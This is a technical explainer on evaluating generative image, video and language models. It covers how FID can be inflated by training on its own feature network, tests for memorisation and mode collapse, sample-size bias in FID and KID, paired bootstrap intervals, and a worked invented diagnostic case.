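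| Version of pMF-B | FID | Inception ratio | SigLIP ratio | CLIP ratio | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 3.31 | 1.98 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Trained on Inception | 0.81 | 0.48 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
| Trained on SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.60 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| Trained on Inception, SigLIP and MAE | 0.94 | 0.56 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Training on Inception features reduced the distance in all six networks, so the model did improve. But the distance fell by three quarters when measured with Inception and by only a tenth with CLIP, so FID greatly exaggerates the gain. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID, so a developer who relied on FID would have rejected that model, even though its images had better object structure according to Yang and colleagues.

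After longer training on Inception, pMF-B's precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76 and its recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67, close to the validation photographs' scores of 0.75 and 0.66. This does not look like mode collapse. Reward training had the opposite effect on LlamaGen, raising its precision and lowering its recall.

People's judgements also suggest that the improvement is real but smaller than FID implies. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes on pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same kind of object. In all three model families, they preferred the fine-tuned models' images to those from the starting checkpoints, but they still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images. The fine-tuned models had trained on three feature networks, so the votes don't measure how people would rate a model trained on Inception alone.

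Training harder on Inception-based scores damaged the images. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 100 and trained pMF-B on both FID and the Inception Score. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09 and the Inception Score from 255 to 660, but the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours. The average ratio over six networks worsened from 13.7 to 50.7. The Inception Score alone could have raised suspicion, since real photographs score only 232.

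Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, found a milder version of this in ordinary training. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps of training on Inception features, the Fréchet distance improved by 29.4% in those features and worsened by 8.5% in CLIP's. They also left pMF-B unchanged and learned a noise pattern to add to its images. Adding the noise improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the noise was clearly visible. In a related failure, FVD improved for video models that had lost motion, even though they hadn't been trained on FVD.

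Their remedy is to add a feature network that keeps training to find differences between real and generated images, while the generator trains to remove them. On a model called JiT-B, this improved the ratio from 8.45 to 6.03, averaged over three networks that were not used in training. Real photographs score 1, so much of the gap remains. Networks kept out of training are a good check for overfitting to the metric, as long as nobody uses them to choose models.

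### Why copies of the training data score well

A model that returns its training photographs can do well on almost every metric discussed so far. Each output is a real photograph, so realism scores are excellent. If the training set is large and the model returns each photograph equally often, the outputs are also varied. FID is near its best possible value because evaluators usually calculate it against the training set.

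Using new photographs as the reference helps only when the training set is small. Chen compared real CIFAR features with each other, and the results give a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose one model returns each of its training images once, and a perfect model produces the same number of new images.

| Images in each set | Copying model against its training images | Copying model against new images | Perfect model against either |
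|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | about 24 | about 24 |
| 25,000 | 0 | about 2 | about 2 |

When FID is measured against new images, a model that copies its training images scores as well as a perfect model, because the training images are a fair sample of real images. The gap between its FID against the training images and its FID against new images is a warning sign, but this gap shrinks as the training set grows.

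But an FID better than that of real photographs doesn't prove copying. Yang and colleagues gave their models no real images during fine-tuning, only means and covariances. For Inception, these are about 2.1 million numbers summarising more than a million photographs. Any copying would probably have started in earlier training.

### Comparing the loss on training and new data

A more sensitive test compares a model's loss on its training examples with its loss on new ones. For a diffusion model, the loss is the error in predicting the noise that the evaluator added to an image. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, explain why memorisation is a natural outcome of training with this loss. With a fixed set of images and unlimited fresh noise, a model achieves the lowest possible training loss by reproducing exactly those images.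 Models usually don't reach that point because they are too small or aren't trained for long enough.

They trained networks from scratch on 512 to 8,192 small greyscale photographs of faces. The networks ranged from about 29,000 to about 240 million parameters. As the networks grew, the loss on new faces first improved, then worsened to a peak, then levelled off above its earlier minimum. But the loss on training faces with fresh noise was lowest in the largest networks. The final loss on new faces was higher when the added noise was weak, so an evaluator who averages over all noise levels may miss part of the problem.

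Stopping early prevented most of the damage. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each network at its lowest loss on new faces, larger networks did better than smaller ones. FID still worsened over a range of sizes before improving again, so the checkpoint with the best loss on new data may not have the best FID.

They also cite earlier findings that the time a diffusion model needs to learn the general pattern doesn't depend on the number of training images, while the time it takes to memorise them grows in proportion to that number. If that holds for fine-tuning, a model would start memorising a set of 100 images 100 times sooner than a set of 10,000. The experiments used small networks without pretraining, so I don't expect the exact proportion to carry over to a large pretrained model.

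The same comparison works for language models with the loss per token. Suppose the starting checkpoint has a loss of 2.3 on both the fine-tuning examples and a set of new ones, and fine-tuning lowers these to 1.2 and 2.0. The gap of 0.8 shows that the model has learned details of its examples that don't carry over. The model has also improved on new text, so the developer may still want to keep it. If the loss on new text had risen to 2.6, an earlier checkpoint would probably be better. Measuring the starting checkpoint on both sets matters because one set may be easier.

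### Looking for the nearest training example

A loss gap doesn't show whether the model produces copies. To check, an evaluator can find the training example nearest to each output. A small distance by itself is weak evidence of copying, since two ordinary portraits may be very similar. The evaluator should compare these distances with those from new real examples to their nearest training examples.

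In a simple version, the evaluator splits the available data at random into two equal halves, trains the model on only one, and records which half contains the example nearest to each output. If the model has learned the general pattern, that example should come from the training half about 50% of the time. With 1,000 independent outputs, a result of 62% would be more than seven standard errors above 50%.

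This test can miss rare copies. If ten of the 1,000 outputs are copies and the rest are evenly divided, the expected result is only 50.5%. The evaluator should also look at the outputs with the smallest distances. The choice of features matters too, because a mirrored or cropped copy can be far from the original pixel by pixel.

Mode collapse can cause the opposite error in the test. If a model generates nearly the same invented face every time, the nearest neighbour might always be in the training half, just by chance. Because the outputs aren't independent, 1,000 of them provide little more evidence than one.

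### Personalised image models

Memorisation and loss of variety are hardest to separate when the fine-tuning set is tiny. A personalised image model, for example, is fine-tuned on a few photographs of a particular subject, such as a dog, so that it can draw that dog in new scenes. Evaluators usually assess subject fidelity (how closely the generated dog resembles the one in the photographs) and how well the image follows the prompt.

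If the evaluator measures fidelity against the photographs used for fine-tuning, an exact copy of one gets the best possible score. Prompt following detects the copying only if the prompt describes something that isn't in those photographs. A copy scores well on both metrics for "a photo of the dog", but for "the dog on a beach", a copy of a photograph taken in a living room scores well on fidelity and badly on prompt following. Both are per-sample metrics, so this disagreement is visible without a population metric.

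A variety score for one prompt would also reveal the copying, but not its cause. A model that returns five training photographs equally often has at most five effective outputs, however many images the evaluator generates. By that measure, it looks the same as a model that has collapsed onto five invented pictures.

Withholding some of the subject's photographs from fine-tuning helps distinguish copying from learning what the subject looks like. Suppose the fine-tuning photographs and the withheld ones have an average similarity of 0.70 to each other. If the outputs have an average similarity of 0.95 to the fine-tuning photographs and 0.70 to the withheld ones, the model is probably copying. If they score about 0.70 against both groups, it has probably learned what the subject looks like. The withheld photographs should be taken in different places from the fine-tuning ones, since a shared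 background can raise the similarity.

### Patterns of overfitting and mode collapse

The main faults differ in how the outputs relate to each other, to the training data and to feature networks that training didn't use.

| Fault | Outputs for one prompt | Distance to nearest training example | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse without copying | very similar to each other | about the same as for new real data | no large gap between the loss on training and new data |
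| Overfitting to the metric | may remain varied | about the same as for new real data | scores from unused feature networks lag or worsen |
| Memorising a large set | may remain varied | much smaller than for new real data | loss much better on training data than on new data |
| Memorising a small set | only a few different kinds | much smaller than for new real data | the same loss gap, and poor results on unfamiliar prompts |

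The microscopy model of Koddenbrock and colleagues fits the first row best, because no gap opened between its training and validation losses. The stress test on pMF-B fits the second row. CoBit-M's overlapping texts could fit either the first row or the last, and searching its training text for the repeated passages would help decide between them.

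## How can collapse be told from noise in a new result?

CoBit-M's outputs overlapped ten times as much as real texts do, which is far too much to be due to chance, but most disagreements are smaller. A developer typically has two scores, such as an FID of 14 before fine-tuning and 16 after, and needs to know how much the score would have moved if the model hadn't changed.

### Why small samples worsen FID

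Even if a generator matches the real data perfectly, the average features of $n$ generated images differ slightly from the true mean. FID squares this difference, so an error in any direction makes the score worse. If the reference statistics are exact, the squared difference adds $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_g/n$ to the score on average.

The covariance part has a bias in the same direction. The estimated covariance is right on average, but the formula subtracts a square root of it. The square root is concave, so its average is lower than the square root of the average, and FID subtracts too little.

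For $d$ uncorrelated, normally distributed features with variance 1, estimating the mean from $n$ images adds $d/n$ to FID on average, and estimating the covariance adds about $d(d+1)/(4n)$. The covariance term is half the size of the mean term with one feature but about 500 times as large with 2,048, because the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of features. Inception features are correlated, so the true ratio is probably lower, but the formula shows why FID needs tens of thousands of images.

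Both parts shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Chen's comparisons of real CIFAR features with each other fit this closely, as FID was 12.2 times smaller with 12.5 times as many images.

Khan (2026), in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?*, measured how the number of images affects FID for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, using two samplers at four step counts each. Using 25,000 images instead of 50,000 worsened FID by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across the eight settings. If the bias is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images, it still adds about 0.66 to the scores from 50,000 images. For one sampler with 25 steps, FID was 21.88 with 50,000 images, 22.60 with 25,000 and 24.37 with 10,000. Based on the first two scores, the $1/n$ rule predicts about 24.8 for 10,000 images.

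The offset ranged from 0.35 to 0.82 across settings, and the 0.16 measures that variation. It isn't the random error of a single FID score, although Khan uses it to set a noise floor of 0.4 for samples of 10,000.

Two models therefore need the same number of images for a fair comparison. Even then, the biases don't cancel exactly, and small samples make a collapsed model look slightly better than it is. In the example with uncorrelated features, a model whose features have 10% less spread also has about 10% less covariance bias. With 10,000 images and a bias of about 3.3 points, like the one in these experiments, the comparison would understate the damage by roughly 0.3 points.

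FVD has the same bias, and video researchers usually have fewer samples. In *Ctrl-Crash*, Gosselin, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion on dashcam videos of car crashes. They kept about 7,500 clips after filtering and set aside a tenth for testing, so an FVD against those test clips would use about 750 real videos. With only 200 generated clips, the estimated covariance has no spread along more than half of the 400 directions in I3D's usual output, so any generator would look partly collapsed.

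### KID and paired intervals

KID avoids the bias by averaging only over pairs of different images:

$$\widehat{\text{KID}}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j),$$

where the $m$ images $x$ are generated and the $n$ images $y$ are real. An image is always very similar to itself, so including the pairs with $i=j$ would inflate the first two sums. Without them, each sum has the right average at any sample size. The estimate can even be slightly negative when the two sets match. A small sample still makes it noisy, though, so KID needs an error interval as much as FID does.

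Ryu, Salzmann and Javed (2026), in *Q-Drift*, show how to get an interval for a difference in FID. They studied quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits and usually degrades its images, and tested a correction to the sampler in seven set-ups with 5,000 prompts each. The interval comes from a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw image indices at random with replacement, so that some images appear more than once and others not at all.
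2. Use the same indices for the images made with and without the correction, and one resampled reference set for both.
3. Calculate the two FIDs and record the difference.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

An unusual prompt or reference photograph affects both FIDs, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. Yang's bands for pass@k use the same idea with maths problems. Six of the seven intervals excluded zero. On SDXL, the correction improved FID from 31.73 to 30.69, with an interval for the change of −1.38 to −0.70. The interval for FLUX.1-dev included zero, running from −0.30 to +0.09, as FID went from 24.14 to 24.06. KID improved in all seven comparisons, but the KID scores had no intervals, so they don't settle whether the correction helped on FLUX.1-dev.

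Across the seven set-ups, the intervals extended 0.2 to 0.5 points to either side. That is a rough guide to the smallest difference that 5,000 paired images can detect, at least between two versions of a model that produce similar pictures. The bootstrap doesn't remove FID's bias, and Ryu and colleagues note that pairing doesn't guarantee that the biases in the two scores cancel.

Their KID scores are averages over 100 random subsets of 1,000 images, all drawn from the same 5,000. Because the subsets overlap heavily, dividing the standard deviation of those 100 values by ten doesn't give a valid standard error. Drawing more subsets can't correct for an unrepresentative set of 5,000.

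A shared baseline can also make noise look consistent. Khan tried seven very slight changes to a sampler, using 10,000 images for each, and FID worsened every time, by 0.17 to 0.28. But all seven differences were calculated from the same baseline score, so if that score was low by chance, all of them would be too large.

### Variation between training runs

A bootstrap interval applies to two fixed sets of weights. Fine-tuning again with a different random seed gives different weights, and how much they differ can't be measured by generating more images from the first run.

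*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports this variation for a small Wan2.1 video model fine-tuned with feedback from a vision-language model. The benchmark was VBench-2.0, which combines 18 dimensions into a total out of 100. Three independent runs scored 55.44 ± 0.26, compared with 52.99 for the starting checkpoint. If 0.26 is the standard deviation, the 95% interval for the mean is about ±0.65, which is wide because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The gain of about 2.4 points is still much larger than that.

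Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. Training on questions about prompt match and visual quality gave a total score of 53.92, and replacing visual quality with physical realism gave 53.55. If each score comes from one run, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about as much as this 0.37 gap. The study also reports each method's best checkpoint, which tends to favour methods whose scores fluctuate more.

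The benchmark's diversity score fell from 58.6 to 29.5 after training on PickScore and to 52.4 after training on VideoAlign, a reward network for video. The 0.26 figure is for a total over 18 dimensions, which averages out much of the noise in each one, so it can't be used as the error for these scores. The 29-point drop is very unlikely to be noise, but I would want repeated runs before calling the 6-point drop a collapse.

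### Finding a collapse that someone planted

Even a precise score may measure the wrong thing. Researchers can test for this by damaging a good set of samples in a known way and checking which scores change.

*CADMA* (2026) tests a new family of scores alongside eight existing ones. It builds on coverage, a relative of recall that draws a ball around each real image and counts the balls containing at least one generated image. The problem is that a single generated image can fill many balls. CADMA therefore pairs real and generated images, using each at most once and pairing as many as possible. From equal numbers of real and generated images it calculates three scores:

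- **Matched coverage** is the share of real images that have a partner.
- **The dropping score** is the share of real images with a generated image nearby but no partner.
- **The collapse score** is the number of generated images near real ones but without a partner, divided by the number of real images.

Suppose there are five real images of dogs and five of cats, and each ball covers all images of the same animal. A model that generates nine dogs and one cat has a coverage of 1, since every real image has a generated one nearby. Only five dogs and one cat can be paired one-to-one with real images, so matched coverage is 0.6, and the dropping and collapse scores are both 0.4. If the last cat becomes a dog too, matched coverage falls to 0.5 and the collapse score worsens to 0.5, but the dropping score falls to zero because it excludes real images with no generated image nearby. A dropping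 score of zero can therefore mean either that nothing is missing or that a whole kind of image is.

The main test used artificial data with seven clusters, or modes, and gradually moved generated samples from six of them into the seventh, so the correct score fell in a straight line from 1 to 1/7. Matched coverage was off by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.21 for ordinary recall and 0.20 for coverage. Most of the existing scores stayed too high. ClippedCoverage, an earlier attempt to fix this, was off by only 0.025, and the remaining five scores were off by 0.09 to 0.26.

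Recall is wrong here partly because it is meant to measure which real images the model can produce at all, and all six modes remained possible until the last stage. But a model that produces a cat only once in a thousand images has lost cats for most purposes, so the straight line is a better standard for detecting collapse.

Replacing good samples with outliers, images of kinds that don't belong in the real set, also lowered matched coverage and at first worsened the dropping score, much as the planted collapse had. The collapse score hardly changed, so it is the more specific of the two scores.

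These metrics can also disagree without any further training. Raising the guidance scale of DiT-XL-2, an ImageNet generator, from 1.5 to 4 worsened the collapse score from 0.042 to 0.145. Matched coverage improved from 0.786 to 0.826, because the share of generated images near real ones grew from 0.83 to 0.97. Most of those additional images had no unpaired real image left to match. Ordinary coverage barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.86.

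Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, planted several faults in data for a two-class prediction task. To imitate mode collapse, they replaced a growing share of each class with copies of one sample. They tested four scores:

- **Quality** compares a classifier trained only on generated data with one trained on real data.
- **Utility** compares the benefit of adding generated samples to the real training data with that of adding as many new real ones.
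- **Indistinguishability** is high when a classifier can't tell generated samples from real ones.
- **Similarity** is high when each sample's nearest neighbours are an even mix of real and generated.

The table shows how each score responded as the fault grew, in the study's default set-up.

| Planted fault | Quality | Utility | Indistinguishability | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one sample per class | worsens | worsens | worsens | worsens |
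| Copies of training samples | no trend | worsens | improves | improves |
| Random noise in the features | worsens | worsens | worsens | worsens |
| Wrong labels | worsens | worsens | no trend | worsens |

Copying from the training data produces a distinctive pattern in which the samples resemble real data more closely but improve a classifier less, because it has already trained on them. The four scores can't separate mode collapse from random noise, because both move all of them in the same direction. A simple measure of variety would, because mode collapse brings the generated samples closer together while noise spreads them out.

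The published trends are rank correlations, which show that a score moved steadily with the fault but not by how much, so even a perfect correlation could come from a change too small to notice in practice. Planted collapse is also simpler than real collapse, because fine-tuned models rarely produce exact copies and their image quality usually changes at the same time. A score that fails these tests is a poor detector, but one that passes could still miss a mild narrowing, such as a model that draws every breed of dog but always facing left.

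### An invented case, check by check

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an image model on a reward. The average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.60, but FID against 10,000 COCO photographs worsens from 14 to 16. The table lists the checks in order, starting with those that could show there is no real problem.

| Check | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Paired interval and new training seeds | the interval includes zero, or the new runs score about 14 | random error |
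| Same sampler settings for both models | the gap closes | systematic error |
| Fresh images from the starting checkpoint | their FID is also close to 16 | systematic error in the original 14 |
| Second reference set and feature network | FID improves with one of them | systematic error, often with a shift in content |
| Recall and variety for each prompt | both fall | collapse |
| Variety among good images only | it falls too | collapse, not just fewer bad images |
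| New prompts, another reward and human raters | the gain disappears | overfitting |

A paired bootstrap puts the change in FID between +1.5 and +2.5, and KID worsens too. The developer repeats the fine-tuning with two new seeds and gets FIDs of 15.6 and 16.5. The three runs average 16.0, with a 95% interval of 14.9 to 17.2. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

**Sampler settings.** The logs show a guidance scale of 5 for the starting checkpoint and 6 for the fine-tuned models. When the developer samples from every model at a scale of 5, the fine-tuned models average 15.5, so a quarter of the gap was systematic error. The developer also tries a scale of 3, in case fine-tuning has made the model respond more strongly to guidance, and a similar gap remains.

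The developer generates 10,000 new images from the starting checkpoint and runs them through the same script. Their FID is 14.1, which rules out a change in software or image compression since the first measurement. These images are also the baseline for the remaining checks.

**Reference set and features.** Against a collection of portraits and product photographs, FID improves from 22.0 to 21.1. Against COCO, the distance still worsens when DINOv2 features replace Inception features. So the Inception network doesn't explain the worsening, but the choice of reference photographs matters, as it did when Lee and Pak changed the number of denoising steps. The images have probably moved toward simpler, cleaner compositions. The worse FID could still be a sign of collapse, because a model's images can shift in composition and lose variety at the same time.

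Recall against COCO falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The developer then generates 20 images for each of 200 new prompts and measures the average distance between images of the same prompt. With DINOv2 features, this distance falls from 0.50 to 0.35, and resampling the prompts gives an interval of 0.13 to 0.17 for the drop. The distance also falls with CLIP features. A general shift toward simpler pictures could explain some of this drop, but a 30% drop within prompts is the first strong evidence of collapse.

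Comparing only good images shows whether the fine-tuned model lost more than bad ones. Human raters accept 60% of the starting checkpoint's images and 90% of the fine-tuned model's. Among accepted images of the same prompt, the average distance falls from 0.44 to 0.34, so two thirds of the original drop remains after the bad images are removed. If the starting checkpoint's accepted images had also averaged 0.34, the fine-tuned model would have lost only bad images. The same reasoning separates lost errors from lost solutions in language models. The check uses human raters because the reward network would accept images that exploit its flaws.

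**Held-out data.** The reward is 0.60 on the training prompts and 0.58 on new ones. A reward network that played no part in the training also prefers the new images, and so do the raters, in 62% of pairs. There is little sign of overfitting to the prompts or the reward. (Had the developer fine-tuned on pictures, this step would also compare the loss on those pictures with the loss on withheld ones.)

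The developer has a model that makes better but less varied pictures. The guidance scale accounts for half a point of the increase in FID. Splitting the other 1.5 points into mean and covariance terms would show roughly how much comes from the shift in content and how much from the lost variety. Since the narrowing is real, the next thing to try is an earlier checkpoint or a stronger KL penalty, scored on the same 200 prompts.
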